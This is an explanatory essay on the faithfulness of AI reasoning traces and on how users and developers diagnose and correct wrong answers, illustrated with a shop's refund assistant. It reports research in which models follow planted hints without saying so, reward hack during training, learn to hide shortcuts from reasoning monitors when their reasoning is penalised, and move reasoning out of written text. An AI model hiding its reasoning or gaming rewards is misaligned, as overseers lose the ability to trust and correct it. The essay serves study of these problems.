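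*CRoS* (2026) gives a clear recipe for such a test:

1. Ask the model questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

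Suppose the shop's assistant correctly answers "14 days" to 100 questions. When customers add "I think it's 30 days", it switches to "30 days" on 40 of the questions, and 10 of those 40 traces mention the customer's suggestion. The rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the suggestion didn't change the answer.

Starting with correct answers makes it more likely that the hint caused the switch. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, because a model could pick the hinted option on a multiple-choice question by chance.

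### How often the reasoning mentions the hint

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the best-known hint study, used six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a trace's length is no reason to trust it more.

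Young repeated the test on 12 open models with the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate was lowest for hints that relied on consistency (35.5%), followed by hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user (53.9%).

These percentages depend partly on how the answers are scored. Young had earlier scored the same 10,276 changed answers in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The percentages also don't show what share of ordinary traces is faithful, because most questions don't contain a planted hint.

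Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models, including the more recent DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for opinions on questions such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, with clues about what the user would prefer to hear. Some clues were in the user's message, while others came from a tool, as if the assistant had looked up the user's emails or browsing history. Some clues stated the preference directly, and others implied it.

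To count in this test, the reasoning had to include a decision to tailor the answer to the clue, not just mention the clue. For all 15 models, the reasoning included such a decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Indirect clues also lowered the rate for every model.

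A low rate matters less if the model rarely follows the clues, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model followed one silently:

silent share = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the clue and the written reasoning states the decision to follow it in 60% of those, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 20% of all answers follow the clue without stating that decision. This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came from a tool.

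This is discouraging for anyone diagnosing an assistant that reads documents. A customer who writes "I think it's 30 days" knows that they wrote it, but if the assistant finds the same claim in an old email, the customer depends much more on the written reasoning to find out about it. However, Gema and colleagues tested preferences, and the effect may differ for facts.

Asking for sources didn't reliably fix the problem. When the researchers told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information, the gap between the two kinds of delivery narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed clues in the user's message without saying so.

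Gema and colleagues also had another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that followed a clue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 when given the conversation, the answer and the reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning lowered the score by no more than about 0.02.

### Training that hides the evidence

Developers can make reasoning less faithful by accident. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a small training run in which a penalty for "reward hacking" also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good grade in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a calculator program might write one that contains only the answers to the test questions.

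*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the change would look like this for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

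| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

By this rough estimate, the number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about 10%. Use of these words fell by 61%, but a model can use fewer of them and still mention a shortcut. Someone who searched the traces for these words would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was getting worse.

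In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't applied to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run wasn't part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

A similar penalty could remove evidence that the shop's customers need. If a developer trains an assistant not to write "I don't know the policy, so I'll guess 30", the assistant might learn to look up the policy or to guess without saying so.

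Rewarding models for good answers can also leave their written reasoning incomplete, even when nobody penalizes the reasoning itself. Young reports that in Anthropic's study, models learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

### Which sentence led to the next?

Hint tests check whether a reasoning trace leaves out one particular cause. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) instead tested whether people could tell how the sentences in a trace depended on each other.

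Levy and colleagues say an earlier sentence influences a target sentence if deleting only the earlier sentence makes the model write a target sentence with a different meaning. They ran the models without randomness, so a change could come only from the deletion. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were from 0 to 10, and only a rating of 2 or lower counted as a change.

One of the problems asks how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. The target sentence in the model's reasoning was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to pick the earlier sentence that it depended on:

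| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | James is doing sprints |
| B | The problem gives three sprints, three times a week, of 60 m each |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | It will first look at the components |

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number. Deleting B makes little difference, possibly because the model can still read the number in the original question. Without C, the model instead begins the target sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

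Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions about traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. For every question, they could see how the target sentence would begin if the right option were deleted. They still chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a background in science or experience with AI.

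People often agreed on the wrong answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same option, and that option was right on 10 of the 25 (40%). The paper's summary gives 42%, but the 40% in the results section is more likely to be right, because no whole number out of 25 comes to 42%.

People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Apparently, people had a consistent idea of how the sentences fitted together, but Qwen's reasoning didn't follow it.

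One objection is that deleting a sentence may change the model's wording without affecting its logic. In the sprint example, the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one, but the model might mention the 60 metres a sentence later and still answer 540. Levy and colleagues measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer, so someone who chose B may still have understood the arithmetic.

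The study shows that people can't predict what the model will write next if one sentence is removed from a trace, even when they have a hint and only four options. That matters to anyone who hopes to fix an answer by finding and changing the right sentence. The study doesn't show that people misunderstand the mathematics in a trace. The models had also solved all the problems correctly, so no one in the study was looking for the cause of a wrong answer.

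### Which steps move the final answer?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did measure effects on the final answer. They stopped a model at each point in its reasoning and had it continue from there 50 times. The importance of a step is the difference it makes to how often the model ends up with its original answer:

importance = share with the same answer after the step − share with the same answer before it

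In a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about a possible error. In the first, it wrote that the error might be in the problem setup, and this made no difference. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the position of a particular point, and it then found a wrong sign. This raised the share from 52% to 94%, so the second step had an importance of 42 percentage points.

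Du and colleagues counted a step as important if it clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. In a small Qwen model's math solutions, written with extended reasoning switched off, only about 2% of steps met that standard.

The other 98% may still have mattered, because the measure picks out only the points where the solution could have gone either way. A step that works out a necessary intermediate result would score zero if the model got it right in every continuation, even though changing that result might ruin the answer.

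Other AI models were poor at finding the important steps by reading the text. After special training, they did better on wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55–60% really were important, compared with 8–16% for right answers. But the important step in a wrong answer was often the one where the model stated its final answer, so identifying it shows where the mistake appears without explaining what led to it.

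Du and colleagues used the same measure in a hint test. They asked a small reasoning model for moral judgments on 100 stories about people who had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one important step. With a hint that the person was not in the wrong, the figure fell to 15%. The answer was usually settled before the reasoning began, so even a trace that mentioned the hint could consist mostly of steps that had no effect on it.

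### When the model needs to write

Some researchers think these results make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B" without any written work, so it has little need to mention the hint. Sydney Von Arx of METR, an organization that tests AI models, studied tasks that models can't do without writing out their steps. So did Scott Emmons and colleagues in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. According to Du and colleagues' summary of these 2025 findings, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

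Du and colleagues' results fit this view. Traces for difficult competition problems almost always had an important step, while fewer traces for easy school mathematics did. This also limits what the experiment by Levy and colleagues can show, because they used school problems that both models always solved. They expect the same difficulty in other subjects but haven't tested it.

The reply is only partly reassuring for the shop's customer, because a model can probably produce "30 days" without writing anything first. If the question involves six purchases, two exchanges and a change of policy, the model depends more on writing out the dates, and a wrong date in the trace is more likely to have affected the answer. Many everyday questions are closer to the simple "30 days" kind.

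Models may also come to need less written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the written text. Astra reportedly made limited use of this technique, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that keeping reasoning useful for monitoring was a core research goal. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worried that later models might do almost all their reasoning this way. Hard questions would then no longer guarantee informative written reasoning.

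### What a summary adds to the problem

The trace may leave out something that influenced the answer, and the summary that the user reads may leave out something that was in the trace. Suppose 60 of 100 traces mention the old email that led the assistant to answer "30 days", and the summaries keep half of those mentions. Then 30 customers will read about the email, and the other 70 can't tell whether the trace or the summary left it out.

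*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 312 papers and reports, concludes that a summary can help people check an answer but can't establish what happened in the steps it omits. For example, the shop's customer can repeat the date comparison in the summary but can't see how the model made it.

In Young's results, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so somebody who read only the answer would usually have seen no mention of the hint. Young suggests that the models suppress this information in their answers, but this may also be because answers are usually shorter and focus on the result.

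### Correcting a step

Young describes a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut short, inserted mistakes into or reworded the written reasoning of Claude models, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake, correcting a mistake at the same point might not change the answer either.

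*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to an answer. Information can pass from the question through the written steps to the answer, or it can bypass the steps. Correcting the steps affects only the first route. In one of the paper's examples, a misleading hint changed the model's answer while the reasoning stayed nearly the same.

The customer who corrects the assistant about April could therefore see different results, depending on where 30 came from:

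| What produced "30 days" | What may happen after the correction |
|---|---|
| The mistaken comparison of dates | The answer changes to "14 days" |
| The model's memory | The assistant agrees that April comes after March but still answers "30 days" |
| An old email that the trace doesn't mention | The answer stays the same, perhaps with a new reason |
| The comparison and the email together | The answer stays the same, although the comparison contributed to it |

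Yu and colleagues also distinguish between accepting a correction to one step and reaching the right final answer. A model can do the first without the second, so the customer has to check both.

If the answer changes, that doesn't prove the faulty step caused the original mistake. In an ordinary chat, the customer can only send a new message, not edit the old trace, and the model writes a new answer with that message in its context. "April is after the change on 1 March" strongly hints that the answer should be 14, and it could lead the model to correct its answer even if the first one came from memory.

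Sometimes there may be no single step to correct. Du and colleagues examined how a small reasoning model arrived at wrong answers to mathematics problems. In 59% of cases, the wrong answer gradually became more likely. In only 24%, one step accounted for at least half the rise, and in another 12%, the wrong answer was likely from the start. Bigger models may behave differently, but even when a user finds one clear mistake, other parts of the trace may also be unsound.

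Finding a mistake in a trace can be useful even if the trace is unfaithful. If the steps are the only support for "30 days" and one of them is wrong, the customer has good reason to reject the answer. They can also put the dates in the right order and work out that the limit is 14 days.

In some systems, the written steps produce the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, which a computer then runs. For the shoes, the model might write a line that gives 30 days for purchases before 1 March and 14 days for later ones. If that line had the wrong date, correcting it and running the program again would change the answer, much as editing Rule 2 did in the shop's rule-based system. The method works for structured problems but not for open-ended questions. The program also doesn't show why the model wrote the wrong date.

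## What helps people repair a wrong answer?

If a language model answers by writing a program, correcting a wrong line changes the answer. The best direct evidence that explanations can help people repair a system comes from a similar setup, in which people edited the numbers the system used.

### Editing the words behind a decision

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, an email program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It started with five example messages in each folder and had 1,185 more to sort. The 77 participants, who had little or no programming experience, were given 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible.

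One group could only give the program more examples, by putting messages in the right folder. The other group could do this too, but they also saw why the program had sorted each message as it had, with a bar for every word it used. They could add or remove words, drag a bar up or down, and undo any change.

| | Examples only | Words shown and editable |
|---|---|---|
| Messages people sorted themselves | 182 | 47 |
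| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Accuracy gained per action, in points | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Final accuracy, out of 100 | 77 | 85 |

Accuracy here is the F1 score, which falls when the program puts messages in the wrong folder or misses messages that belong in a folder. People who could edit the words made fewer changes, but each change improved the program about twice as much. On average, they removed 7 of the program's 10 original words and added 34 of their own.

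The gain in understanding is less certain. In the test, people read short messages and explained how such a program would sort them. Only those who had edited words could see a list of the program's words during the test. Most of the gain came from spotting words with no obvious link to the topic, which the list would have made easier.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing the words from the effect of editing them, because the same group could do both. In Koenemann and Belkin's search experiment, people needed fewer rounds when they could edit the added words, but not when they could only see them.

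Examples can also work better than explanations if people provide enough of them. Kulesza and colleagues later rebuilt the programs from the sorted messages alone, using every word in them. The programs from the group that had only given examples scored 94, and those from the other group scored 87. People can repair some systems without understanding them, as long as sorting another message is quick.

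### Why a language model's weights are different

EluciDebug estimated how common each word was in each folder:

share = (extra count for the word + times it appears) / (all extra counts + all words in the folder)

The extra count starts at 1 for every word, and dragging a bar up increases it. Suppose the program's vocabulary has 50 words, and the hockey folder contains 100 words in total, two of them "goalie". The share for "goalie" is (1 + 2) / (50 + 100) = 2%. If someone raises its extra count to 12, the share becomes (12 + 2) / (61 + 100) = 8.7%. "Goalie" now counts as stronger evidence of hockey, as the person intended.

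A language model has no weight that stands for "refund period" alone, so a customer wouldn't know which of its billions of weights to change or what else the change would affect. Kulesza and colleagues chose their simple classifier partly because people could follow a complete explanation of it, and they left open whether the approach would suit other models.

People using EluciDebug also made corrections in the explanation itself. If an assistant writes that it relied on an old policy, the customer can reply to that sentence, but editing it wouldn't change the calculation behind the answer.

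EluciDebug adjusted the extra counts as the folders grew, so that a correction wouldn't lose its effect. Otherwise, if the hockey folder grew to 1,000 words and "goalie" appeared 20 times, an extra count of 12 would raise the word's share only from 2% to 3%.

### Marking suspicious steps

Most current aids help people look for the fault but don't let them edit the model. ReasonDiag, the tool Chen and colleagues built for *When the Chain Breaks*, divides a reasoning trace into sentences. It checks factual claims against web pages and translates logical steps into formulas that a program can test. It then marks likely errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them.

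Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's error detector on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged contained one. At those rates, it would flag about 26 sentences in a trace with 10 errors, and about 8 of those sentences would contain an error. GPT-5, with a simple prompt, found fewer errors (66%) but raised fewer false alarms (43% of its flags were correct). Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from wrongly flagging an early step and then everything that followed from it.

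Sixteen people used the tool on two long traces. One of them, a mathematics student, followed a wrong answer back through a 97-step trace to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit but not lowered it. On average, participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. The study had no comparison group without the tool, and a high rating doesn't show that people found the right step.

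Participants found it harder to explain why a step was wrong than to locate it, especially for logical errors. Several also complained that the tool "only marks it but does not resolve it". In the shop example, the tool might flag "April comes before the change", but the customer would still have to correct the assistant and check the new answer.

ReasonDiag also needs a reasoning trace to work on, and many products show only summaries. But Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full reasoning in March 2026. ReasonDiag can check a detailed summary, but not the steps the summary leaves out.

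### Learning where a model tends to fail

Users could also learn a model's typical errors before they rely on it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use an AI to answer each of 20 questions. Participants then read descriptions of what GPT-3.5 was good and bad at, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when the model would fail, but the effect varied greatly by subject:

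| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. Practice may explain some of the overall improvement, since everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no untaught group. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so they may have understood the descriptions better than most users would.

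These lessons may also become less useful as models improve. In a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 got five types wrong at least a third of the time, and these accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such type, so someone who learned to watch for it would have been warned about only 11% of the model's errors.

This kind of teaching helps people decide when to check an answer. A customer who has learned that assistants often give outdated policies has a reason to open the shop's policy page. But if the page gives 14 days, the customer still has to find out why the assistant's answer was wrong.

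### Reviewing decisions in a fixed order

Khanna and colleagues gave people a procedure for finding faults. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) adapts a debriefing method that the US Army developed for its soldiers. A facilitator first explains the rules and the AI's objective. For each decision, the reviewers then go through four points:

1. What was supposed to happen?
2. What did happen?
3. Why did it happen?
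4. What can we learn from it?

At the end, they look for lessons across all the decisions.

The 65 participants knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched an AI player lose a game and looked for 10 bugs in a diagram of the moves it had considered and the results it predicted. In one bug, the AI predicted that a building would produce two soldiers of a certain type in a round, when it could produce only one. Anyone who knew the rules could notice this without knowing how the AI worked.

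| | With the review process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the 10 bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that described a real bug | 18% | 12% |

Both groups saw the same diagram, so the procedure caused the difference in their results. The procedure may have helped partly by making people thorough, because the review group had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. But even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the bugs, some of which Khanna and colleagues had exaggerated to make them easier to notice. People only had to find the bugs, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have fixed them.

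The shop's customer could ask themselves similar questions. The receipt gives 14 days, the assistant answered 30, and the customer never mentioned when they bought the shoes. Writing this down takes a minute and helps the customer decide what to try next.

### What practitioners need

People who build AI systems have much better tools than the customer, but they struggle too. For the master's thesis *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), Beekman watched eight engineers and researchers use a diagnostic toolkit for about half an hour each. They examined a small model that summarized or simplified academic papers. The toolkit let them run the model on many texts, change its settings, compare results side by side and see which input words had influenced an output.

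Seven of the eight began with a baseline run to learn how the model behaved, although one of them adjusted the model's instructions first. All of them compared several kinds of evidence before drawing a conclusion, and six explicitly looked for differences between runs. They also valued being able to save their settings and notes so they could remember what they had tried.

Still, six needed outside help to make sense of the results, such as looking up a measurement or asking another language model about it. Most of the work didn't get past early exploration. Half an hour was short, and the toolkit was an unfinished prototype that Beekman had designed. But more data about a model evidently doesn't help much if people don't know how to use it.

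One engineer wanted to change the instructions and rerun a single bad example, which the toolkit couldn't do. A customer can do this easily by asking the question again in a new chat with one change. But the customer can't keep everything else the same, because the search may return different pages and the company may have changed its hidden instructions or the model. They also don't know how the assistant usually answers, so they have no baseline.

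### Tracing a failed run to one step

Assistants that act in many steps leave long records, and a wrong final answer may come from a mistake much earlier in the record. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer.

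Researchers usually look for the earliest step that could have saved the run:

faulty step = the smallest k for which replacing step k, and rerunning everything after it, can give the right result

Suppose the shop uses a team of agents:

1. One agent searches for the refund policy and finds "14 days (30 before 1 March)".
2. Another notes that the limit for the April order is 30 days.
3. A third writes this in an email to the customer.
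4. A fourth checks the spelling and sends the email.

Correcting the email at step 3 would make the run succeed, but so would correcting the earlier note at step 2. Taken literally, though, the definition could place the error at step 1, the search. The search found the correct policy, but a different search might have found a page that mentioned only 14 days, which the second agent couldn't have misread.

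Rerunning a long task to test every step takes a lot of compute, so BLADE has a model judge the record of the run instead. The model works out which earlier steps each step relied on, checks whether each step used the information from them properly, and then chooses the faulty step from the whole record. On five sets totaling 1,228 failed runs, BLADE identified the faulty step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model did when asked directly which step was at fault.

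Knowing only which steps relied on which gave mixed results. Also checking how each step used its information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four sets where Guo and colleagues tested it. In the shop example, a record that the note came from the current policy would make the policy look like the problem. Only comparing the note with the policy would show that the second agent misread the policy.

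Models have become much better at this since the first benchmark. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 systems. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested 12 models on runs from the same collection:

| | Named the right agent | Named the exact step |
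|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, short runs (9 steps on average) | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, long runs (29 steps on average) | 78.6% | 39.3% |

The two models in the table had the highest scores for the exact step. The percentages suggest that Zheng and colleagues used only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a few runs more or less would noticeably change the percentages. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that naming the step is much harder than naming the agent. A near miss may still help someone who can read the record, so *DeFA* (2026) also counts how often a method gets within one or three steps of the fault.

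A model's activations may also contain more information about the fault than the model gives when asked. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small Qwen model, and it found the exact step where the fault occurred in 47.6% of short runs. The best of three ways of asking the model found it in 14.3%.

Annotators can disagree about which step caused a failure, which makes such scores less certain. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer collection, Who&When Pro, whose creators knew where each fault was because they planted errors in successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

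*HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task and finding where they diverge. A customer who gets "30 days" in one chat and "14 days" in another could similarly compare the links, if they know from the receipt which answer is right. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Tyen and colleagues that models are poor at locating their own reasoning errors but can correct them once told where they are. Pointing out the faulty step may therefore be the most useful help a user can give.

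### Which repair fits which fault

An ordinary user can't change the weights or rerun a single hidden step, but has several other options:

| Repair | Faults it fits | In the shop | Does it last beyond the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Unclear question | Add that the shoes are from April | No, the customer has to include the date again next time |
| Supply a document | Missing or outdated source, old fact in memory | Paste in the current policy | Usually not, unless the product lets the customer save it for later chats |
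| Remove a document | Outdated source | The customer deletes an old policy they uploaded, or an employee takes down last year's page | Yes, but the customer's change affects only their own chats |
| Restart | Misleading earlier message, unlucky random choice | Open a new chat without the question about boots from February | No, and the same mistake may return |
| Correct a step | Misread source, slip in reasoning | Point out that April comes after 1 March | No |
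| Report the fault | Any fault the user can't fix | Send the shop the question, answer and link | Only if somebody at the shop or the AI company fixes the cause |

A correction in a chat becomes part of the context but doesn't change the model's weights. It can improve later answers in the same chat, but a new chat normally starts without it. Some assistants save notes from earlier chats, so the customer's correction might carry over to new ones. It still wouldn't help the next customer, and the note could become outdated if the shop changed its policy again.

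If the customer doesn't know which fault they are dealing with, the order in which they try these repairs can narrow it down:

1. They open a new chat and ask how long they have to return shoes bought on 3 April. If the answer is now "14 days", the missing date or something in the old chat probably caused the mistake.
2. If the answer is still "30 days", they paste in the current policy. A change to "14 days" suggests that the assistant hadn't received the policy, or that an old page or the model's memory had outweighed it.
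3. If the assistant has the date and the policy but still answers "30 days", it is probably misreading the policy or confusing the dates. The customer can ask it to quote the relevant line and compare the two dates, then correct the step that is wrong.

Any of these answers could also change by chance, so it helps to repeat a step in another new chat. An employee who has replaced last year's page should ask again, about orders from before and after the change.

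### When checking is worth the cost

Every aid in this section takes time. Participants in Khanna and colleagues' study had a 30- to 40-minute tutorial and then spent 10 to 40 minutes on each decision. A customer who needed 30 seconds for each of ReasonDiag's 26 flagged sentences would spend 13 minutes on one trace. People also tend to ignore explanations when they can't see how reading them would benefit them, according to research that Kulesza and colleagues cite.

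A rough estimate shows when a check is worthwhile:

value of a check = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of acting on the wrong answer

Suppose the shoes cost $80, one in ten of the assistant's answers about refunds is wrong, and opening the policy page would reveal 80% of the mistakes. The check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $80 = $6.40, which justifies a minute's reading. Spending 13 minutes on the assistant's reasoning makes more sense for a long calculation that the user can't look up than for a policy that is one click away.

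Once the customer knows the limit is 14 days, finding out why the assistant answered "30 days" won't save them any money on these shoes. The shop has much more to gain from finding out. If 500 customers a month ask about refunds and 5% miss the deadline because of the wrong answer, 25 people lose $80 each, or $2,000 a month. An employee could spend a whole day on the diagnosis and still save customers more than the employee's time cost, but might never start unless somebody who noticed the mistake reported it.
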